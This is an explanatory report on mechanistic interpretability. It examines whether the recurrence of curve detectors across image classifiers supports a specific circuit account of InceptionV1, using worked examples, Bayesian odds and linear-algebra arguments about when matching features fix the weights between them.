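# Whether Recurring Features Show That One Circuit Explanation of a Network Is Correct

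## Features, circuits and InceptionV1

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what a trained neural network computes, and how, from its weights and internal activity. Much of the early work studied image classifiers, and it found that networks with different designs, trained separately, often contain the same kinds of internal detector, such as those for edges, curves, and boundaries between sharp and blurred textures. Researchers have also published detailed accounts of how such detectors work inside one network, InceptionV1. This report asks whether the recurrence of the detectors is evidence that the accounts of their wiring are right. Answering that question requires some vocabulary and a fairly concrete picture of a single detector.

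### What one unit computes

A convolutional network processes an image in layers. The output of each layer is a stack of grids, or channels, and each channel holds one number for every position in the image. To compute one of those numbers, the layer takes a small window of positions in the previous layer's output, multiplies every value in the window, in every channel, by a learned weight, and adds up the products. It then adds one more learned number, the bias, and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. This last step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. For output channel j at position p:

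out_j(p) = ReLU( b_j + Σ_c Σ_d W[d, c, j] · in_c(p + d) )

Here c runs over the input channels and d over the positions in the window. Take a window of two by two positions, two input channels A and B, and a bias of −4:

| Position in window | Value in A | Weight for A | Value in B | Weight for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| top left | 3 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| top right | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| bottom left | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
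| bottom right | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The products add up to 7 for channel A and −1 for channel B. With the bias the total is 2, and ReLU leaves it at 2. Now slide the window one step to the right. The old right-hand column becomes the left-hand column, and suppose the new right-hand column reads 0 and 2 in channel A, 1 and 0 in channel B. The total is −1 + 0 − 4 = −5, so the output is 0. (The −5 is the unit's pre-activation, which researchers often inspect because it shows how far a silent unit was from firing.)

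A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position, which is why researchers use "neuron" or "unit" for a whole channel rather than a single position. Sharing weights also makes them fairly easy to look at. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) points out that the weights between two convolutional layers form a four-dimensional array, whose dimensions are horizontal offset, vertical offset, input channel and output channel. Fixing the two channels leaves a small picture, with positive weights where the earlier neuron excites the later one and negative weights where it inhibits it.

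### The network

*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced the network under the name GoogLeNet; interpretability researchers call it InceptionV1. Its makers trained it on about 1.2 million labelled images to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet challenge. An ensemble of seven versions won the 2014 classification contest with a top-5 error of 6.67%, meaning that the top five predictions did not include the right category for about one image in fifteen. The network has 22 layers with weights and around 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group of people to go through one at a time.

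Curve detection happens near the input, in these layers:

| Layer | Main operation | Grid | Neurons | Typical detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 7×7 convolution | 112×112 | 64 | edges at a fixed offset (Gabor filters), colour contrast |
| conv2d1 | 1×1 convolution | 56×56 | 64 | edges, whichever side is darker |
| conv2d2 | 3×3 convolution | 56×56 | 192 | lines, corners, tiny curves |
| mixed3a | Inception module | 28×28 | 256 | early curves, small circles, triangles |
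| mixed3b | Inception module | 28×28 | 480 | full curves, spirals, object boundaries |
| mixed4a | Inception module | 14×14 | 512 | complex shapes, three-dimensional geometry |

An Inception module has four parallel branches and stacks their outputs. One branch is a 1×1 convolution, one applies a 1×1 convolution and then a 3×3 convolution, one applies a 1×1 convolution and then a 5×5 convolution, and the last pools neighbouring values before a 1×1 convolution. The 1×1 convolution before a larger one is a bottleneck that saves computation. In the 5×5 branch of mixed3b, which contains most of the curve detectors, the bottleneck reduces the 256 channels of mixed3a to 32, from which the 5×5 convolution computes 96 output channels.

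No single stored weight links a neuron in mixed3a to a curve detector in mixed3b, because every path between them runs through the bottleneck. Researchers therefore multiply the weights into the bottleneck by the weights out of it and treat the product as the connection. Voss and colleagues call the result expanded weights. Expanded weights describe the network without the ReLU that follows the bottleneck.

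In this literature, "InceptionV1" means one set of trained weights and the exact operations that use them. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, compared a PyTorch copy of the model with the original and found small differences in a normalisation layer. These differences changed the model's behaviour significantly until she corrected them.

### Features and families

The vocabulary for what goes on inside such a network comes largely from an essay by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), *Zoom In*. They define a feature as a function that takes an input, such as an image, and returns a single number. Inside a network, they take features to be directions, which are weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer, though in many cases a single neuron is enough. This definition is broader than the one in Bereska and Gavves's (2024) review, *Mechanistic Interpretability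 for AI Safety*, which reserves the word for units of representation that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors. Under the broader definition, the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars still computes a feature, though a "polysemantic" one, with several unrelated meanings.

The curve detectors of mixed3b are the best-studied features in the network. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) examined ten of them in *Curve Detectors*. Each responds to curved lines and boundaries in one orientation, with a radius of around 60 pixels. The response weakens as the curve rotates away from that orientation, and curves more than 45 degrees off produce the most negative pre-activations. Brightness, texture and colour make little difference. The neurons also respond to curves with a wide range of other radii, and partially to straight edges at the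 right angle.

Neuron 379, one of the ten, fires in 11% of cases across the dataset, usually weakly. Drawn curves of the right shape and orientation raise its activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average. Without seeing the activations, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way and unrelated images. With activations weighted by size and frequency, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the neuron's output. Cammarata and colleagues attributed the rest to noisy images that activated the neuron and to labelling errors, since many of the "unrelated" images turned out to contain faint curves.

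Each curve detector responds to only a narrow range of angles, and together the detectors cover the full range. They form what Olah and colleagues call a family, a set of features in one layer that detect small variations of the same thing. Rotating an image that excites one curve detector gradually lowers that detector's activation and raises the activation of the detector for the next orientation.

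However, Cammarata and colleagues report that single neurons leave two large gaps and some smaller ones in the range of orientations they cover. "Double curve" neurons, which each respond to two quite different orientations, help to fill these gaps. Neighbouring layers also contain curve neurons. Those in conv2d2 and mixed3a respond weakly to the opposite orientation as well, unlike the mixed3b detectors. By mixed4a, it is hard to say whether a unit detects a curve or, for instance, the rim of a cup.

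Gorton revisited these gaps with a sparse autoencoder, a second model that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a few features from a large learned dictionary. It approximates the activation vector x as b + Σ f_i(x)·d_i, where each d_i is a direction and f_i(x) is the strength of that feature. A penalty during training keeps most of the strengths at zero. Researchers usually use the method because of the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks store more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. Her autoencoder found curve detectors for some of the missing orientations. It also split one double curve neuron mainly into two single-curve features and a leftover double-curve feature, which shrank as she raised the penalty. So which features belong to a family depends partly on whether one counts neurons or directions.

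### Circuits and the claim of universality

Olah and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the network, made up of a set of features and the weighted connections between them. The connection between two features is the small picture of weights described above if both are single neurons in convolutional layers, or the corresponding combination of weights if they are combinations of neurons. For example, an early curve detector in mixed3a, a full curve detector in mixed3b and the 5×5 grid of expanded weights between them form a very small circuit.

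Under this definition, any handful of connected neurons would qualify as a circuit. Researchers publish something more specific, a circuit account, which is a claim about which circuit computes a given feature or behaviour, and by what steps. The difference matters because researchers agree on the weights of InceptionV1 but can still disagree about which of those weights produce the response to a curve, and how.

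Olah and colleagues organised their essay around three claims, which they called deliberately speculative. The first is that features are the fundamental units of neural networks, correspond to directions, and can be studied rigorously. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which can also be studied rigorously. The third, universality, is that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They modelled these on Theodor Schwann's three claims about living cells from 1839, one of which, on how cells form, turned out to be badly wrong. If universality held in full, one could imagine a periodic table of visual features that applied to every model. They did not think circuits research would collapse if universality were mostly false, but it would become a different sort of enterprise, in which researchers would have to pick a few important models and study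 each from scratch.

The universality claim covers both features and circuits, but the two have somewhat separate histories. According to *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), research on universality began with the finding that many neurons correlate highly with neurons in retrained versions of the same model, and the work on InceptionV1 then tried to extend the idea from features to circuits. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) discusses feature universality and circuit universality under separate headings.

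Universality also has a strong and a weak version, which Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) distinguished in *A Toy Model of Universality*, a study of small networks trained on a problem from algebra. Strong universality is the hypothesis that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality is the hypothesis that common principles govern the solutions, but that the features and circuits implementing them in any given model are somewhat arbitrary. Bereska and Gavves give much the same definitions and list possible sources of the variation under the weak version, including random seeds, training settings and choices of architecture. Each version can be applied to features and circuits separately, so someone could hold the strong version for curve detectors and only the weak version for the connections that produce them.

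### What can be alike across networks

"Recurrence" means that matching features or circuits appear in independently trained networks. Networks trained separately may not be fully independent. The seven GoogLeNet models in the winning ensemble all started from the same initial weights, which Szegedy and colleagues attribute mainly to an oversight, and differed only in how they sampled the training images and in what order. A feature common to all seven would be weaker evidence of a general tendency than one common to seven networks with separate random starts.

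The weakest sort of match is response convergence, in which units in different networks respond alike to the same inputs. Researchers test for it by showing the networks the same images and comparing their activations, without examining the weights. Chughtai and colleagues doubt whether comparisons of internal representations capture what researchers want to measure, because networks are highly nonlinear and "may learn similar features in different ways".

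Connectivity convergence is a match in the weights. According to Olah and colleagues, demonstrating it would require finding analogous features over several layers of several models, then showing that the same weight structure forms between them in each model. The comparison has to allow for differences that don't affect what a network computes. The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so the neurons need relabelling first. Scale is also partly arbitrary, because doubling all the weights into a ReLU unit, along with its bias, and halving all the weights out of it leaves the next layer's input unchanged.

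Two networks converge in causal structure if interventions on matched parts have matching effects. The standard intervention is ablation, in which a researcher replaces a component's activation with zero, with its average, or with its value on some other input, and observes what changes downstream. For example, silencing the curve detectors for one orientation might weaken the response to circles by a similar amount in each network. Researchers cannot establish this kind of convergence from the weights alone, even if they can read them all. A large weight from a unit that rarely fires may contribute almost nothing on ordinary images, and a detector may still fire after losing one input if the others are enough to keep its activation above zero.

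## Setting out the inference from a recurring feature to one circuit

Curve detectors appear in many image classifiers. A reader who knows this may well find a detailed account of their wiring in InceptionV1 more convincing as a result. Whether the recurrence supports that account depends on several assumptions that are easy to make without noticing.

Call the curve feature F and the account of its wiring K. In outline, K comes from Olah and colleagues, who traced the full curve detectors of mixed3b mainly to earlier curve and line detectors. The weights from an early curve detector to a full one of similar orientation are positive along the shape of the curve. On their reading, the full detector fires when the early detectors pick up a matching tangent at each point along the curve, and early detectors of the opposite orientation inhibit it. The argument from F to K then has five steps:

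1. Units that respond like F appear in many independently trained networks.
2. These networks therefore compute F, as InceptionV1 does. This needs the premise that the units compute the same feature, and not different features whose responses happen to correlate.
3. There is therefore a common way of computing F. This needs the premise that networks with the same feature compute it in the same way.
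4. InceptionV1 therefore computes F in the common way. This needs the premise that what is typical of such networks holds in this one.
5. K is therefore the correct mechanism of F in InceptionV1. This needs the premise that K describes the common way and that no rival account fits equally well.

K first appears in the last step. Steps 1 to 4 lead only to the conclusion that some common way of computing F exists and that InceptionV1 shares it, which could be true even if nobody had worked out what that way was. Finding out requires reading the weights of at least one network. If that network is InceptionV1, its own weights are the evidence for K, and the other networks add little. If it is a different network, the argument depends on comparing circuits rather than on the recurrence of the feature.

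Olah and colleagues do not argue for their account in this way. They give seven arguments that the mixed3b neurons really detect curves. Three of these draw on the circuit, but none appeals to other networks. When researchers do invoke universality, they often argue in the opposite direction, from a circuit they already understand to other models. Rai and colleagues, in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, say universality matters because many circuit studies used toy or small models, and their lessons would transfer to larger ones if the circuits were universal. The inference above is supposed to help establish that researchers have understood the circuit in the first place.

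### What the premises ask for

The premise that the units compute the same feature is probably the safest of the four for something as simple as a curve, but it still needs checking. Olah and colleagues warn that a detector for fur texture and a sophisticated detector for dog bodies could correlate highly and still differ in important ways. InceptionV1 also has units for circles, spirals and S-curves, which Olah and colleagues do not count as curve detectors, and many photographs that excite one of these would excite a curve detector too. Matching units by their responses to ordinary photographs could therefore pair a curve detector in one network with a circle detector in another. Testing the units on drawings of isolated arcs at different angles would distinguish them better.

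It is harder to defend the premise that networks with the same feature compute it in the same way. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021) contains a helpful example. The neurons in question respond to fine texture on one side and smooth or blurry texture on the other, each in a particular orientation. Before looking at the weights, Schubert and colleagues remarked that one could imagine many different circuits with this behaviour, and at least two ways for the orientation to arise. A network could start with texture detectors that have no orientation and arrange them side by side, or it could start with units that are already oriented and combine those. The researchers settled the question by examining the weights, which favoured the side-by-side arrangement. Had the feature determined its own wiring, they would not have needed to look. (Matching features do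 fix the weights between them under some conditions, but these are demanding.)

Recent work on language models also gives some reason for doubt. *What, Where, and How* (2026) compared circuits in two models that process code, using two languages. Both models had circuitry devoted to the same concepts, but they processed those concepts at different depths, and their circuits built up differently over the layers. The study concludes that universality is "a property of content, not of computational organisation". This comes close to denying step 3, but it rests on only two models, and the study's design cannot show whether the differences came from training data, architecture, initial weights or the course of training.

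Weights can also differ for reasons unrelated to what the networks compute. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) found that, for transformers trained from different random seeds, rotating one network's activation space to line up with the other's made their features match. Weight measurements should then differ across seeds even if the networks are doing the same thing, while activation measurements should look alike. Rotation doesn't explain such differences for the neurons of InceptionV1, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately. A rotation that mixed the neurons would generally change what the network computes, whereas relabelling and rescaling them would not.

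Another difficulty is that "the same way" has no fixed meaning. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), universality might refer to features, the roles of neurons, circuits or algorithms, and researchers rarely distinguish these. The paper reports that networks trained to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division can share an overall algorithm even though their mechanisms vary in detail. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) likewise disputes an earlier claim that networks trained on this problem learn entirely separate circuits. Two networks could therefore use the same algorithm to compute a feature but implement it with different weights. K describes the weights between particular families of neurons, so evidence for it must show that networks compute the feature in the same way at the level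 of the weights.

The inference also moves from what is typical of networks to what holds in InceptionV1. If nineteen networks in twenty computed curves the same way, InceptionV1 could still be the exception. It is also not a particularly typical network, since most of its curve detectors sit behind the bottleneck of an Inception module, which AlexNet, an earlier image classifier, lacks.

An argument from typical cases is more useful when nobody can examine the individual case closely. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues were in roughly this position in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They studied attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote whatever followed it. In small attention-only models, they had strong causal evidence that these heads account for most of the models' ability to use earlier text. For large models, they argued in part that many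 of their measurements changed smoothly with size, so the simplest explanation was a common mechanism. They rated their evidence for large models as medium and correlational. InceptionV1 is small enough that researchers can inspect the circuit itself, so there is much less reason to rely on the indirect argument.

The last premise, that K has no equally good rival, is a claim about how thoroughly researchers have searched for alternatives. Olah and colleagues saw nothing in the weights to suggest a second cause of firing, but they reported many smaller weights whose role they did not understand. An account that gave those weights a larger part in the computation would at least be worth testing.

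### What researchers claimed between 2020 and 2022

The idea that recurring features have recurring circuits first appeared in this literature as a question, which Olah and colleagues posed in March 2020. They started from the widely accepted fact that the first layer of a vision model learns Gabor filters. If later layers also contain meaningful features, they asked, would it be surprising for the same features to form in different models? And if several layers have analogous features, wouldn't it be natural for them "to connect in the same ways"?

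Olah and colleagues presented this explicitly as an expectation. Showing it would require evidence that connectivity converges across several models, and they described their own evidence as anecdotal because they had not yet put enough work into comparing networks. They had seen a couple of low-level features that seemed to form in AlexNet, InceptionV1, InceptionV3 and residual networks. The same features seemed to form in models trained on Places365, a different image collection, and in plain convolutional networks trained from scratch on ImageNet. All of this evidence concerned recurring features rather than connectivity. They came to suspect that universality was likely true, but left open whether low-level vision was the rule or the exception.

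The researchers seemed to be planning a direct comparison of curve circuits. In their first paper on the curve detectors, later in 2020, they explained that they had started writing one paper on the family and then split it into three, covering the neurons' behaviour, their circuits, and a comparison between models. The second paper, *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), came out on 30 January 2021. Its contributions note mentions a division between the neurons' behaviour and how they are built, but not a comparison. The contents page for the series still describes the first paper as one of three, but lists only the first two.

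The series therefore never supplied the evidence that would bear most directly on step 3 for curves. Researchers abandon planned papers for many reasons, so we can infer little from this about what a comparison would have found.

In March 2022, Olsson and colleagues summarised the earlier work on InceptionV1 more confidently, writing that some well-characterised families of neurons recur across networks of different architectures and that "the same circuits appear to implement them". They cited the 2020 essay by Olah and colleagues for the recurrence of the neurons and *High-Low Frequency Detectors* for the claim about circuits.

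The citation supports the sentence for that one family, because Schubert and colleagues found similar high-frequency and low-frequency components behind the detectors in three other networks. It does not support the sentence for curve detectors. Olsson and colleagues' wording is defensible because they wrote "at least some families" and "appear". However, curve detectors are the best-known family in the series, and a reader could easily think that somebody had published a comparison of curve detector circuits.

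### Two ways for uniqueness to fail

Calling K "the correct mechanism" implies that it is unique in some sense, but it might not be, for two different reasons. Different networks might compute F differently, or several accounts of how a single network computes F might fit that network, even when its weights are fully known.

If AlexNet detects curves with a different circuit, that counts against circuit universality but not necessarily against K. K is about InceptionV1 and could be exactly right even if it described no other network. A rival account of InceptionV1 itself is a much more serious problem for K, because it would remain even if circuits were perfectly universal.

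A thousand exact copies of InceptionV1, for example, would share every feature, every weight and the result of every ablation. Response convergence, connectivity convergence and causal-structure convergence would all be complete. Yet a researcher who could not choose between K and a rival by studying the original could not do so by studying the copies either. A different network might have weights that make the choice easier by providing a new test, but its agreement with the original would not by itself settle the choice.

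The same worry applies to features and directions in language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of researchers who found a direction in a model's activations that they could use to steer it towards or away from refusing a request. The survey points out that this does not imply that the direction is the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one. An intervention can show that a component matters without showing that an explanation built around it is the only one.

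Two circuits may look like rivals when they are not. Dutta and Gurevych (2026) studied how language models copy a sequence of tokens. They held the task fixed and varied how common the tokens were, using four frequency bands and a control condition, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The circuits differed in structure and seemed to specialise in particular bands, but these differences did not correspond to differences in function. They call this phantom specialisation. On their evidence, a researcher who extracts two different subgraphs has not necessarily found two mechanisms. Two accounts are rivals in the relevant sense only if at most one of them can be true of the network.

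### How far recurrence should move the odds

Bayes' rule makes it possible to put the argument in terms of evidence rather than proof. Let K′ be a rival to K, and let R be some new finding. Then:

odds of K against K′ after R = odds before R × P(R | K) / P(R | K′)

P(R | K) is the probability of the finding if K is true, and P(R | K′) is its probability if K′ is true. If the two probabilities are equal, the finding does not change the odds of K against K′.

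Suppose that under K′ the circuit relies almost entirely on the line detectors, and the early curve detectors contribute almost nothing. To use invented numbers, suppose someone initially thinks K is three times as likely as K′. They also think curve detectors would form in 95% of training runs if K were true and in 90% if K′ were true, perhaps because the wiring in K is a little easier to learn. They then find curve detectors in four more networks. Each finding multiplies the odds in favor of K by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Together, the four multiply the odds by about 1.24, raising them from 3 to 1 to about 3.7 to 1.

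Now suppose they had edited the weights of InceptionV1 instead. Olah and colleagues regard this as the way to falsify a circuit account, since someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of changing it. Removing the contribution of the early curve detectors should badly weaken the response to curves under K and make little difference under K′. Suppose the probability of a weakened response is 90% under K and 10% under K′. If the response does weaken, that result is nine times as likely under K, so the odds in favor of K rise from 3:1 to 27:1.

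| Finding (invented numbers) | Multiplies the odds by | Odds for K, starting from 3 to 1 | Probability of K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| F in four networks so alike that they count as one | 1.06 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| F in four independent networks | 1.24 | 3.7 to 1 | 79% |
| F missing from one network | 0.5 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| Weight edit turns out as K predicts | 9 | 27 to 1 | 96% |

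With these numbers, it would take 41 independent networks with curve detectors to provide as much evidence as the one weight edit. A single network without them would cancel the evidence from about thirteen networks with them, since the probability of finding a network without them is 5% under K and 10% under K′.

Crediting feature recurrence with even a small gain is fairly generous. K and K′ are both claims about InceptionV1, and both assume that it has curve detectors. Finding curve detectors in AlexNet is relevant only if the way InceptionV1 computes them is evidence of how readily other networks acquire them. Someone who sees no such connection should give the finding the same probability under both accounts, and finding the feature in more networks would then not favor either one.

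The percentages in the table also assume that K and K′ are the only candidates. Suppose a third account says that line detectors and early curve detectors are both necessary. It would predict the same result from the weight edit as K does, so the edit would count heavily against K′ but wouldn't help us choose between K and the third account.

Some details of a feature may be more informative about its wiring than its presence alone. Curve detectors respond slightly to short lines perpendicular to the curve, which is called combing, and the researchers who studied them saw it in many models, including some trained on Places365. One explanation they suggested is that combing is a side effect of a convenient way to wire a curve detector. If so, its recurrence would be some evidence of shared wiring. They also suggested that important curves in the world often have such lines attached, like the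 spokes of a wheel or the marks on a clock face, in which case quite different circuits might all learn to respond to them. They did not clearly favour any one explanation.

Feature recurrence is much better evidence about whether F is an accident of one training run. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that another network would have a 5% chance of having curve detectors if they were an accident and a 95% chance if training on photographs tended to produce them. Each independent network that has them then multiplies the odds against an accident by 19, and four multiply them by about 130,000. Someone who started at 100 to 1 in favour of an accident would end at about 1,300 to 1 against it. In practice the networks would not be fully independent, so the true figure would be lower, but the variety among the ones that Olah and colleagues looked at helps. Finding the feature in AlexNet and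 in residual networks makes it unlikely to be a peculiarity of Inception modules, and finding it after training on Places365 makes it unlikely to be a peculiarity of ImageNet. All of these were convolutional networks trained on photographs, though, so the feature could still depend on something that such networks have in common.

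## Working out whether matching features fix the connections between them

Step 3 of the inference requires that networks with the same feature compute it in the same way. Whether they must is partly a mathematical question, and a case small enough to work through by hand shows several ways they might compute it differently.

### Two circuits for the absolute value

Take two tiny networks whose input is a single number x, normally between −3 and 3. Both output the absolute value |x|, and both have two hidden ReLU units:

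Circuit A: ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Circuit B: 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 3) + 3

Circuit A has one unit for positive inputs and one for negative inputs. In Circuit B, the second unit outputs x + 3, since x + 3 is never negative in the normal range. The circuit's output then reduces to 2·ReLU(x) − x, which is again |x|.

| Test | Hidden units in A | Output of A | Hidden units in B | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
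| x = −1 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 2 | 1 |
| x = 2 | 2, 0 | 2 | 2, 5 | 2 |
| x = −1, second unit set to zero | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 3 |
| x = −5 | 0, 5 | 5 | 0, 0 | 3 |

The circuits' outputs agree exactly in the normal range, so more inputs from that range would never distinguish them. Setting the second hidden unit to zero does distinguish them, as does an input of −5. These two tests are related, because the second unit of circuit B is zero only when x is −3 or lower. Ablating it therefore puts the network into a state that it hardly ever reaches in normal use. A researcher could avoid this by replacing the unit's value with its average. With inputs spread evenly from −3 to 3, the average is 0.75 in A and 3 in B. At x = −1, A then outputs 0.75 and B outputs 0, so this test also distinguishes the circuits.

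The first hidden unit poses the bigger problem for the inference. It computes ReLU(x) at the same scale in both circuits, and the output matches too, yet the weight from this unit to the output is 1 in A and 2 in B. So two networks can share an upstream feature and a downstream feature on every normal input and still connect them differently. Nobody trained these circuits, so whether trained networks do the same is an empirical question. The best-known candidate examples are the Clock and Pizza algorithms for modular addition.

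### When matching features do fix the weights

The two circuits can differ in that weight only because their second units differ. If every upstream feature matched, they could not. Write h for the list of upstream activations and y for the downstream pre-activations, so that y = Wh + b, where W holds the weights and b the biases. Over any set of inputs,

Cov(y, h) = W · Cov(h)

Here Cov(h) records how the upstream features vary with one another, and Cov(y, h) records how each downstream feature varies with each upstream one. If Cov(h) is invertible, then

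W = Cov(y, h) · Cov(h)⁻¹

This is ordinary linear regression. The right-hand side contains only activations, so if two networks have the same upstream activations and downstream pre-activations on the same inputs, they must have the same weights connecting those layers. The averages then determine the biases. This result doesn't depend on how the networks learned or what their earlier layers look like.

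In circuit A, for example, three inputs are enough to determine the output weights and bias. At x = 0 both hidden units and the output are zero, so the bias is zero. At x = −1 only the second unit is active, and its weight must be 1 to produce an output of 1. At x = 2 only the first is active, and its weight must also be 1. The same three inputs give weights of 2 and −1 and a bias of 3 for circuit B. Someone who could see all the hidden units could therefore tell the circuits apart without an intervention.

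This is probably the best argument that recurring features bring recurring circuits with them, and it shows how much has to recur. A curve detector in the 5×5 branch of mixed3b takes input from 32 bottleneck channels at 25 positions, so it has 800 incoming weights. Because the layer uses the same weights everywhere, matching the 32 channels would be enough to match all 800 activations. Matching all 256 channels of mixed3a instead would not be enough, because the bottleneck lies between mixed3a and the curve detectors and has its own ReLU. The bottleneck is like the hidden layer of the |x| circuits, which had different units even though the circuits' inputs and outputs were identical.

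In a linear network, an intermediate layer can vary widely without changing the output. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied networks with two layers of weights and no ReLU. Multiplying the first layer's weights by any invertible matrix Q, and the second layer's by the inverse of Q, changes the hidden activations but not the output. For a task that required linking items to their places in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues found a perfect solution whose hidden activations, plotted as points, formed the outline of an elephant. The similarities between items' hidden activations therefore revealed nothing about the hierarchy. A ReLU network has much less of this freedom, because most choices of Q would change its output, but the example shows the risk of inferring an intermediate layer from what surrounds it.

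The other condition is that Cov(h) be invertible, which fails if one upstream feature is always a fixed weighted sum of the others plus a constant. Some change to the weights then makes no difference on any of the inputs, so regression cannot detect it. In the simplest case that Braun and colleagues describe, a network learns from a single training example, and one of its weights can take any value because the network doesn't use that weight on the example.

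Something similar can happen in larger networks if researchers compare them on too few inputs. In *Beyond Coordinate Gauge*, Truong and Phan (2026) trained five networks to classify handwritten digits and looked for the rotation that best lined up the last hidden layer of one with that of another. The layer had 512 units, so samples of 100 or 500 images could not cover every direction, and rotations that differed only in the uncovered directions fit equally well. Truong and Phan measured how much this ambiguity affected their results and found that it did not explain them. Anyone who inferred weights from matched activations would need a similar check.

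### Silent units and unmatched features

The regression uses pre-activations. If only the outputs after the ReLU match, each zero output gives an inequality instead of an equation, because the pre-activation could have been just below the threshold or far below it.

*Geometric framework to predict structure from function in neural networks* (Biswas and Fitzgerald, 2020) works through a case with two inputs and no bias. The unit responds with 1 when both inputs are 1, and with 0 when the first is 1 and the second is −1. Without a ReLU, w₁ + w₂ = 1 and w₁ − w₂ = 0, so both weights must be ½. With a ReLU, the second condition becomes w₁ − w₂ ≤ 0, so infinitely many pairs of weights produce the same responses, including (0, 1) and (−1, 2).

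The second weight is still positive in every solution, while the first may be positive, zero or negative. If we also know that the weight vector's length is less than 1, the first weight must be positive too. Biswas and Fitzgerald use this kind of reasoning to find connections that must exist in any network with the observed responses, even if their strengths remain undetermined. This is fairly encouraging for circuit accounts, which tend to include claims about which connections excite and which inhibit, because it may be possible to establish a connection's sign without establishing its strength.

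The curve account in InceptionV1 relies on inhibition, the kind of connection that silent units make hardest to determine. Neuron 379 fires in only 11% of cases, so matching its outputs in another network would give only inequalities for the remaining 89%. Suppose the early detectors for the opposite orientation are always silent when the full curve detector fires. The firing cases then give no information about the weights from those early detectors. The silent cases show only that the combined inputs were not enough to make the unit fire, and a negative bias might have kept it silent without any inhibition. Researchers who have both networks can avoid this problem by reading the pre-activations, but not by matching units on how strongly they fire.

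Biswas and Fitzgerald also assume access to all the relevant neurons, as in whole-brain recordings of very small animals. Comparisons of image classifiers rarely come close to this. More often, a researcher matches a few recognisable families and leaves the rest. Let h_m be the matched upstream features and h_u the unmatched ones, so that y = W_m h_m + W_u h_u + b. Regressing y on the matched features alone gives

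W_m + W_u · Cov(h_u, h_m) · Cov(h_m)⁻¹

The second term is the part of the unmatched features' contribution that can be predicted from the matched ones. Both networks have the same total but can divide it differently between the two terms. In the |x| circuits, if the inputs are evenly spread, regressing the output on ReLU(x) alone gives a slope of 0.4 for both networks, even though the true weight is 1 in one and 2 in the other.

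The error would disappear only if the unmatched features were uncorrelated with the matched ones or had no net effect on the detector. Neither seems likely for curves, because edges, lines, corners and textures tend to occur together in photographs, and the many smaller weights that Olah and colleagues could not explain may together have a substantial effect.

### How correlation weakens the result

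Even if every feature had a match, the matches would only be approximate in practice. How much this matters depends on how strongly the upstream features correlate.

Suppose u is the activation of an early curve detector and v that of a line detector at the same place and a similar angle. Shift and scale both so that they have a mean of zero and a variance of one, and let their correlation be 0.98. One network computes its full curve detector with weights (1, 0), entirely from the early curve detector. Another uses weights (0.5, 0.5). The difference between their responses is 0.5u − 0.5v, and its variance is

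0.25 × (1 + 1 − 2 × 0.98) = 0.01

The root-mean-square difference is therefore 0.1, against typical responses of about 1, and the two detectors correlate at 0.995. Most people would call them the same feature, even though the first is made of curves and the second is half made of lines. A circuit account is supposed to show what a detector is made of.

The general formulas for this pair of weights are √((1 − ρ)/2) for the difference and √((1 + ρ)/2) for the correlation between the responses, where ρ is the correlation between u and v:

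| Correlation between u and v | Root-mean-square difference in response | Correlation between responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.975 |
| 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.995 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, Cov(h) is no longer invertible and the responses are identical. Weights can also differ substantially when Cov(h) is invertible but close to non-invertible. If two detectors read the same upstream activations and their responses differ by ε (root-mean-square, after removing the averages), their weight vectors can be as far apart as ε/√λ, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Cov(h). When the eigenvalues are 1.98 and 0.02, they correspond to u and v moving together and moving apart. With ε = 0.1 and λ = 0.02, the weights can differ by about 0.71, which is the distance between (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5). A layer with 800 inputs, many of them neighbouring positions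 in the same photograph, probably has some eigenvalues that are much smaller relative to the largest.

An image that raised u by 1 and left v at its average would distinguish the two detectors, because the first would respond with 1 and the second with 0.5. An ablation would also distinguish them. On an ordinary image with u and v both at 1, they respond alike, but setting u to zero lowers the first detector's response to 0 and the second's only to 0.5.

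Correlation affects training as well as measurement. If two sets of weights give almost the same responses, they perform almost equally well on the training task, so separate runs might well end up with different weights. But training often penalises large weights, which could break the tie. The squares of the weights add up to 1 for (1, 0) and to 0.5 for (0.5, 0.5), so a penalty on this sum would favour the even split in every run.

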